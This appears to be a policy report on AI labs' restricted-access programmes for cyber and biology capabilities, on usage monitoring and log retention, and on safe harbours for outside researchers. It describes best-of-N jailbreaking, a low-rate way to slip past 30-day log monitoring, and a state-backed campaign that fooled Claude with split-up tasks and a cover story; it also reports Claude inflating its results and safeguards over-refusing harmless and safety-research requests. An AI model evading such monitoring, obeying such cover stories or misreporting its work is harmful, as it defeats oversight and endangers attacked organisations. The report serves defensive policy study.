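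Anthropic can also refuse an organisation because of where it operates or whom it serves. Its October terms mention the risk that a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and call for more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

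### Biology access for institutions

Biologists have a similar problem, as in the earlier example of the failed virus experiment. Safeguards that block a larger share of dangerous requests can also block more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

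OpenAI gives organisations access to restricted biology capabilities through its Life Science Research Special Access Program. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers linked to weapons. The system card for Astra describes a similar programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, which verifies the institution, reviews the proposed use and monitors activity afterwards.

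The biology programme is stricter than the cyber programme, which individuals can join. One reason may be that a laboratory has a biosafety committee, locked rooms and equipment that someone can inspect, while a person working alone usually has none of these. The consequences of a mistake in biology are also harder to reverse. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that quickly. However, the rule that applicants must already be OpenAI customers has nothing to do with safety, and it excludes careful public laboratories that buy their AI elsewhere.

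The Rosalind Biodefense Program is open to more kinds of applicant, including universities, non-profits, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies. It provides free API access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-sciences model, for defensive work such as detecting outbreaks, modelling epidemics and developing medical countermeasures. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants who will do the work, when and where, what they could achieve with different amounts of funding, and how they will handle biosecurity and control access. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive. It does not give detailed feedback on rejected proposals, but it accepts revised versions.

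OpenAI prioritizes projects with a clear plan for sharing their results. That makes sense for a public subsidy, but sharing them could be unsafe if a team discovered, for example, a weakness in outbreak detection that an attacker could use. Reviewers should ask which results the team would withhold as well as which it would publish.

Anthropic announced its own Life Sciences Verification Program with Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Joining the cyber programme does not give users access to the biology capabilities. Separate vetting is the right choice, because being approved as a penetration tester does not show whether someone can be trusted with advice on biological viruses.

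### Vulnerabilities found and vulnerabilities fixed

Counting the flaws that defenders find and fix gives a rough measure of a cyber programme's success, but biology programmes have no equivalent. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

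Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Many have a few volunteer maintainers, who must read each report, decide whether it is correct and write a fix. The table shows how far the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical had moved through this process by 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
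| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports to maintainers without an independent check, at the maintainers' request, so the last two rows are not strictly a subset of those above. Only 14% of the reported flaws had patches. Anthropic pointed out that it had sent many of the reports recently and might have missed unannounced fixes. It also acknowledged a shortage of people, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had disclosed to them.

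Progress remained slow over the summer. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public ledger and reported the results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger contained only 2,736 and listed 202 of those as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, which is still less than 2% of the claimed findings.

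Garrity also found that the model overstated how serious the flaws were. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Other people had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in showing that raw AI findings need expert checking, but Garrity's figures come from Anthropic's records.

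OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning tool, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high or critical flaws. In August it announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system, and three critical flaws in a database. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google fixed. The August results show what the model can do when experts use it, but they come from OpenAI's own work and don't measure how much the vetted users have achieved.

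The security writer Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the early Glasswing results. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check. He also rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, Anthropic gained little safety by restricting Mythos, since attackers could have used another model.

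The other evidence mostly goes against him on that point. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla's result was a large improvement on that of the same developer's public model. The evidence better supports his point about patches. Companies used Claude Security with a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers. For defenders, having someone available to make the repair can matter more than having the most capable model.

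### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access lets defenders use a powerful model for a period when most attackers cannot. That period ends when anyone can get a comparable model without effective safeguards, and an open-weight release would end it most completely. When OpenAI launched its pilot in February, it wrote that many models with strong cyber abilities would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones.

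In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could release them without protection against misuse. The estimate covers all rival models, so a comparable open-weight model could arrive later than the first of them. OpenAI had a model with a similar kind of ability by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attackers could not use it freely because OpenAI also restricted access, but the next company to develop such a model might not.

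Defenders cannot spend the whole period searching for flaws, because each flaw takes time to repair. Suppose verifying a flaw takes a month, patching it takes two weeks, and users take 45 days to install the patch. Two weeks is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and 45 days is roughly how long researchers customarily wait after a patch before publishing the details. The whole process then takes about three months. If a comparable unrestricted model appears after six months, only flaws found in the first three months will be fixed in time. If it appears after 12 months, defenders get nine months of useful searching.

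Even this assumes that maintainers can handle every report as it arrives. Anthropic counted 97 patched open-source flaws in late May and 421 in September, an increase of roughly 95 a month. The ledger listed 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed. If the dashboard's patch count was accurate, about 1,900 of these were still unpatched, and maintainers would need another 20 months to fix them at that rate. The figures are too inconsistent for a precise forecast, and some of the reports are minor or wrong. But the backlog is so large that searching for more flaws won't by itself make open-source software much safer before the head start ends.

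The unreported findings are a separate danger, because anyone who stole the list would have many possible targets without needing Mythos. In September, more than 23,000 of these findings were not yet in the ledger.

In response, Anthropic has shifted its support towards repairs. Its Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The fund covers patching live flaws, automating repairs so that other projects can copy the method, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether each one is safe to install, so some projects may need money for maintainers' time more than credits.

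Restriction is most useful for companies that can repair their own products quickly, and for the most dangerous flaws in open-source software if someone prioritizes fixing them. It becomes harder to justify as other models catch up, because once attackers can download a comparable model, refusing defenders access mainly leaves them with a weaker tool. Developers should review their restrictions whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and loosen those that no longer keep any capability from attackers.

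### Who benefits from early access

The companies that receive restricted models first compete with companies that don't. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, were Glasswing launch partners. By June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Axios observed that selective access also lets AI companies make money from models they consider too risky to sell to everyone. Fortune reported that OpenAI saw sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

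A security company with early access can find flaws in its own software, which protects its customers and is hard to object to. It can also learn what the model does well and build better products than rivals who have never used it. OpenAI tells applicants to its Daybreak partner programme that it offers partners help from its engineers to build and launch such products. A start-up outside the programme would have to compete without that help.

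OpenAI replies that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to use objective criteria and automated checks so that small defenders can qualify on the same terms as large ones. This is a good answer for the lower tiers, but it does not cover the first testers of Astra's full cyber abilities, whom OpenAI chose and would not identify. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic also declined to name the organisations it added in June. Without names, outsiders cannot tell whether either company favoured its best customers.

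Anthropic justifies its selection by how many people an attack could affect. On that basis, it makes sense to start with operating systems, browsers and power companies. Anthropic has also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 need them, the 200 participants in Glasswing in June were 0.1% of that total. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing.

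Small defenders have had an easier route since then, at least for routine work. AppSec Santa (2026) describes an early applicant to the Cyber Verification Program who was blocked one morning and approved three hours later. Public work connected to an organisation, such as published research or conference talks, seemed to help those first applicants. Individuals with a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access, including the Mythos models, but they still cannot apply for the two higher tiers. An independent penetration tester who works for clients needs to form or join an eligible company. This is a reasonable requirement for someone who wants to attack other people's systems, but meeting it takes time and money.

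Other countries have also had to wait. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The June expansion helped, and Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible. But a foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access must still pass a review involving the US government.

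Countries outside the programme get some protection from it, because a patch for OpenBSD or Firefox protects users everywhere. But such patches don't protect software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or railway controls, and the people who maintain that software are unlikely to be among the first to get access.

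## Monitoring use, withdrawing access and protecting good-faith research

A provider learns from vetting who its users are and what they have promised to do, but it has to record how they use the model to find out whether they keep those promises. A typical log contains the user's prompts, the model's answers and the labels that classifiers attached to them. OpenAI keeps such logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or if the company needs them to prevent harm. Some features also store data for longer. For example, data from a batch job can stay on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes it.

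### From a flag to a ban

The classifiers described earlier can block a dangerous answer as the model writes it, but some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Almost all of these requests would look like ordinary refused requests on their own, but someone who reads them together will recognise the attack at once.

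Automated systems therefore flag suspicious patterns in the stored logs, and a person may then read the flagged exchanges. For Anthropic's most capable models, only a small group of approved reviewers can do this, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open a customer's data. If a reviewer confirms a violation, the provider can warn the user or suspend or permanently close the account. A warning suits someone who misunderstood a rule, but a real attacker who receives one learns that they have been detected and can move to another account.

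In serious cases the provider may also contact the authorities. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its scanner flags so that a person can review them, even when it stores nothing else for that customer.

A patient attacker can avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer period than the provider keeps its logs. Suppose the provider keeps 30 days of logs and investigates any account with 100 suspicious requests in that period. An attacker who sends three a day never has more than 90 in the logs, but sends almost 1,100 in a year. Keeping logs for longer would catch this attacker, but the provider would hold more of other users' private data. It could instead delete the text after 30 days and keep only a count of each account's suspicious requests, which reveals much less.

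### Customers who want nothing stored

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their data, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it has no stored text to compare with later requests. OpenAI's version does not cover batch jobs or fine-tuning, so a research team with patient records may have to give up the batch discount.

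In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew this option for its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business customers had to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. OpenAI took a different approach in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies.

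Anthropic soon announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models, but not the Mythos models, with zero data retention for their own internal work, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

The table shows the two companies' arrangements in November 2026, including Anthropic's new system, which it planned to introduce in phases.

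| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are kept | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere, except for flagged images | Nobody at OpenAI, except for flagged images |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | No human reviewer at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
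| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text only | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud platform, at least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, with no need for review by Anthropic's staff |

After written notice, OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on a zero-retention customer for particular models. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks.

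Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for example because someone has stolen its API key. But if the customer is the attacker, it learns what triggered the alert. OpenAI partly addresses this by receiving the category and severity of each alert, which it can act on. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems running for customers on temporary zero retention. But neither company's staff would necessarily see the text that explains an alert, so both depend heavily on having chosen trustworthy customers.

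Zero retention also makes appeals harder. If OpenAI suspends a customer because of an alert, its staff cannot look up the conversation to see whether the system made a mistake, so the customer has to supply the evidence. A research team with zero retention should therefore keep its own record of every test.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state backed it.

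The group's operators built software that connected Claude to common security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. After a person chose a target, the software divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

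Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it extracted. People approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Based on the speed and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

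The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results, which made the work less efficient.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second. Speed alone could not have exposed the group, since ordinary programming agents also work faster than people. Anthropic says the cover story let the group avoid detection for long enough to launch the campaign, but does not say when the campaign began. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic took days or months to notice it, and the time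 to detection is probably the most useful thing to know about a monitoring system.

Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans could not remove the group from networks it had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed that access to other teams for longer operations. For those victims, the notification probably mattered more than the ban. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

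The case is good evidence that monitoring can catch an attack after the model has been fooled. But one success does not show how often monitoring works, and attacks that nobody notices are not reported.

Anthropic is also the only public source for most of what happened. It named none of the victims and did not publish its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It could see what the group did with Claude, but not with other companies' models. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, a use it recommends at the end of its account. Outsiders have to take much of the account on trust, though none of this makes it false.

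Anthropic has since published more cases. Malpedia's entry for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links to an Anthropic misuse report from September 2026 and lists 37 similar case labels for that report. The increase could reflect more misuse, better detection or fuller reporting.

A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by hiring testers to run mock campaigns without telling its monitoring staff. If the staff caught 30 of 50 mock campaigns and 30 real ones, about 20 real campaigns probably escaped. The number would be higher if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

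### When the suspicious user is a researcher

Monitoring can also flag researchers whose tests look like misuse. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus documented what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

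Southen is one of the paper's authors, and much of its other evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to start research. The evidence shows that suspensions happen, but not how often.

Fear of suspension can also affect what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues write that researchers have an incentive to study less sensitive problems, and that some people share their findings only with close contacts. Meta's Llama models are popular with red teamers partly because they can attack a downloaded model without risking an account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

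Longpre and colleagues also compared seven companies' policies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Protection for researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reason | Offers an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's discretion | No | No | No |
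| Cohere | Allows attacks on its model if testers report harmful outputs | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

No company did all three things in the last three columns. An appeal is of limited use when the company gives no reason for the suspension, because the researcher has to guess which request caused it.

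### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would agree not to sue people for good-faith research. It would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. It would also give up claims under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns unauthorised access to computers, and under a section of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act on bypassing technical protections. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was in good faith.

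In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid harming users and leave other people's private data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This gives the company time to fix a flaw without letting it suppress the finding indefinitely.

The company must not be the only judge of good faith. Anthropic and Meta had both reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher whose results embarrassed the company had to rely on its goodwill. Legal action is also a real risk. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by arguing that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

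A company cannot promise protection from criminal charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

A promise not to sue does not help a researcher who has already lost their account. Under the second promise, the technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it penalised by mistake. The company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers and give them API keys, with each organisation responsible for any misuse of its keys. Or it could keep control of approvals and offer an independent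 appeal.

Longpre and colleagues sketch a version that combines advance registration with appeals. Before starting, the researcher registers an API key, an affiliation, a timetable and the sensitive topics the tests will cover. If the company's systems flag the account, staff check whether it is registered and can suspend it if it isn't. If it is registered, they verify the affiliation, compare the flagged requests with the plan, and check whether the researcher has followed the rules on reporting flaws. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and contact the institution, and the researcher can appeal.

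### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI was the first company to act. In January 2024, after reading a draft of the paper, it extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous.

OpenAI has since opened other routes for reporting flaws. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could enable abuse but are not conventional security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these include ways to evade a suspension or ban. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for universal biology jailbreaks into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Such programmes authorise only particular tests, so they do not help people whose research falls outside their scope.

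Anthropic's terms were narrower in January 2026, when CyberScoop described them. They covered testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and Anthropic asked researchers to coordinate with it on when to publish.

That month, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers standard terms called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties bring claims. This covers most of the legal proposal, but the announcement contains no promise to keep researchers' accounts open. It also names no adopters, although it mentions Anthropic as a HackerOne customer. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, and researchers can check for one before testing.

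Outside assessments can encourage companies to disclose their policies on legal action against good-faith evaluators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), for example, includes a question about whether each developer does so. Because the question covers only disclosure, a company could presumably satisfy it by publishing a policy that gives researchers no protection.

The technical safe harbour has made less progress than the legal one. In the grant programmes described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic still apply their ordinary usage rules to the researchers they fund.

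### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Providers have good reason to worry that attackers would claim the protection meant for good-faith researchers. GTG-1002 told Claude that its attacks were defensive tests, and it could have told Anthropic's staff the same thing.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people do, which a company or court can examine afterwards. Someone who steals data or publishes a dangerous exploit too early would lose that protection. This argument is persuasive for protection from lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit probably does little to deter a state-backed group abroad, so a promise not to sue honest testers gives such a group almost nothing.

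It is less persuasive for suspensions, because an attacker with a working account can do harm before anyone examines the evidence. Registration helps because it would have required GTG-1002 to describe its plan in advance and name an institution that Anthropic could phone. HackerOne also limits its protection to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so permission to attack Claude would not have covered attacks on 30 other organisations.

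A provider can also keep an account open while still blocking dangerous answers. Many safety tests, like the translator's comparison of Welsh and English, need only a record of refusals. A researcher who needs the dangerous answers should go through the stricter vetting for restricted capabilities.

The registration proposal treats affiliation with a recognised institution as evidence of good faith. This should change, because it would have counted against an independent artist like Southen. References and a record of responsibly reported flaws could serve as evidence instead. Longpre and colleagues accept that their proposal needs more engagement with counterarguments and more evidence about its effects.

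### A checklist for a fair suspension

- Notice: Tell the user immediately which account or project is suspended. Give a warning first, unless waiting could let someone cause serious harm.
- Reason: Name the rule and identify the requests that appear to have broken it. The provider can do this without revealing how its detection system works.
- Appeal: Give the case to someone who did not make the original decision, preferably from outside the company. Let the researcher submit a registered plan and their own logs.
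- Deadline: Decide within a fixed period, such as the 30 days that Longpre and colleagues suggest. Keep the relevant logs until then, because a provider that deletes them on its usual 30-day schedule could destroy the evidence before the appeal ends. If the researcher wins, extend any API credits by the time lost.

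## What outside researchers can study, and whether they can repeat it

A researcher with credits and a secure account may still be unable to answer a research question, because an API that returns only text gives little information about how the model produced it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access AI safety researchers need and sorted it into five kinds.

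### Five kinds of access

In an earlier example, a translator in Cardiff suspected that a model refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Welsh than in English. The table shows what she could learn with each kind of access.

| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | What the translator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts and collect answers, sometimes with token probabilities | How often the model refuses in each language |
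| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Whether extra examples of Welsh refusals close the gap |
| Inspecting | Read the weights, or the numbers the model computes as it answers | Whether a harmful request produces the same internal pattern in both languages |
| Modifying | Change those numbers while the model runs | Whether that pattern causes the refusal |
| Background information | Learn about the training data and methods, or compare related models | Whether the training data contained few Welsh refusals |

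She can measure the gap between the languages by sampling alone, but token probabilities would let her do it with far fewer requests. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, an API that returns probabilities might show a 55% chance of refusal in a single request. From text alone, she would need nearly 400 answers to the same prompt to estimate that chance to within five percentage points.

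Fine-tuning lets a researcher test a remedy. Some safety tests also need it, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not.

A researcher who inspects a model's activations might find a pattern that is strong when the model refuses a request in English and weak when it is given the same request in Welsh. To test whether this is more than a correlation, and the pattern causes refusals, she has to modify the model as it runs, for example by copying activations from the English run into the Welsh one. If the model then refuses the Welsh request, the part she copied probably carries information that the refusal depends on. Researchers also set parts of a model to zero to see which behaviour disappears.

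Without background information about a model, researchers can explain a result by something that never happened. Bucknall and Trager give the example of *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an online essay that assumed OpenAI had trained a model on people's ratings of its answers and used this to explain the model's odd behaviour. Several sources later told the author that the model had not had this training, so the explanation no longer applied, although the odd behaviour was real.

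### Who had which access in 2023

In April 2023 Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied. In the table, "internal" means the researchers or their organisation had built the model.

| Authors | Internal | API | Open-weight | More than one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratories | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
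| Company and university together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

About 70% of the company papers used internal models, compared with one of the 18 university papers. University researchers mostly used models whose weights they could download.

Only six papers relied on an API alone, and five of those were evaluations, which test what a model does. None of the 25 interpretability papers or 19 alignment papers relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, which few APIs then offered.

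The sample is small and centred on companies. Bucknall and Trager started with papers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added papers that cited those. Their totals therefore can't show what share of all safety research happens inside companies. The contrast between company and university papers is better evidence because it compares the two groups' methods rather than their numbers. But the sample includes university papers only if they cited a paper already in it, so this contrast may not hold for academic work in general.

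Published papers also leave out the projects that researchers gave up. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers to learn about those projects. Seven, all based mainly at universities, reported that access often decided which projects they pursued. One said that a question about how models respond to fine-tuning was impossible to study without a practical way to fine-tune one. Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which researchers cannot study in small open models.

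### What a research API still lacks

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" for researchers they trust. It would provide token probabilities, more information about each model, control over how the API picks tokens, and fine-tuning. It would also keep old versions available and offer families of models that differ in only one respect, such as size.

In August 2023, OpenAI's API showed the five most likely next tokens and let customers fine-tune its original GPT-3 models. Anthropic and Google offered neither feature as standard. None of the three companies let outsiders inspect or modify a model's internals or see its training data.

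Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's data retention rules still mention fine-tuning, so customers can presumably still fine-tune some models. In December 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could still get token probabilities from some providers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). But *API-TAIL* (October 2026) describes commercial APIs as returning only generated text. Developers also sell families of models, such as OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Luna, but a researcher who finds a difference between Astra and Luna can't attribute it to size without knowing how their training differed.

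The largest omission is access to internals, which Bucknall and Trager left out of their own proposal because internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. The second reason has weakened, since at least one such method now works well enough for a company to use it on customers' conversations. OpenAI monitors activations in its GPT-5.6 Sol model to catch harmful answers. Outside researchers cannot check how well this works, because they cannot see the activations.

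The sensitivity of internals is still a serious problem. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out the weights approximately. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers, which represents each token by 6,144 numbers at every layer, or about 270,000 numbers per token. A researcher who downloaded all of them for 74,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, would have as many numbers as the model has weights. Those numbers would not by themselves reveal the weights, but a developer would be reckless to allow unlimited downloads.

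Most experiments need far less. The translator could send code that measures the strength of one pattern and returns a single number for each of her 4,000 requests. Researchers can also modify activations, or train a small classifier on them, without seeing the values. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could map where a model stores information without seeing the exact numbers, but another objected that such a service would still reveal the number and size of the model's components.

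A public service already gives researchers remote access to the internals of open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes this service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports. Researchers use the NNsight programming library to specify which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs the experiment on its own hardware and returns the results. This helps university groups that cannot afford the processors to run a large model themselves.

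NDIF shows that researchers can do interpretability work remotely, but it does not have to protect the weights of its models, which anyone can download. A developer offering the same service for a private model would have to limit what each experiment returns and check that nobody was combining many small results to reconstruct the model. This would take more work than running NDIF, though companies already do similar work to detect distillation.

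### Insiders' models and outsiders' models

Staff at a developer may also have access to a better model than anyone outside does. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from around late June 2026, argues that outside safety groups should make closing this gap one of their main priorities for the next year. It appeared while the US government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

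The essay lists five causes of the gap, starting with the one its author expected to be the most severe. A company may never release its best model, or may release it months after its own staff start using it. Safeguards may block outsiders but not staff. Outsiders may face prohibitive prices or rate limits, and they may be unable to fine-tune the model for their own work.

The author worries most about researchers who want to use AI to speed up their work. In one forecast cited in the essay, the best models make software research 2.8 times faster in June 2028 and 84 times faster in February 2029. Outsiders with models three months behind would work 2 times faster on the first date and 9 times faster on the second. The insiders' advantage would grow from 1.4-fold to about 9-fold, even though the delay stayed the same. These figures depend on a forecast of rapidly accelerating progress, and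 the author expects them to overstate the gap for the kinds of work outsiders do.

The essay also suggested that the models of mid-2026 might be the last the public could buy, though its author put the chance at about 10% in the comments. OpenAI has since sold the more capable GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary customers. But it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public versions have safeguards that staff may be able to switch off.

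A commenter pointed out that using a model and studying it require different things. People who want help with programming mainly need the best model, soon and at a reasonable price, while researchers studying how models behave may learn more from an older model that they can fine-tune or inspect. It also helps if they can write the beginning of the model's answer and see how it continues. Companies could therefore give these researchers much of the access they lack without releasing their newest models early.

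### Do safeguards block safety research?

The essay's author doubted that safeguards were a serious obstacle, and had not seen outside safety researchers complain of refusals. Several people then complained in the comments. One, who works on AI control (the study of how to prevent harm from an AI system that might be working against its users), said cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue", even on the older Claude Opus 4.8. Another, at the research organisation Forethought, was blocked "reasonably often" over about five days while asking Fable 5 to review documents about long-term strategy.

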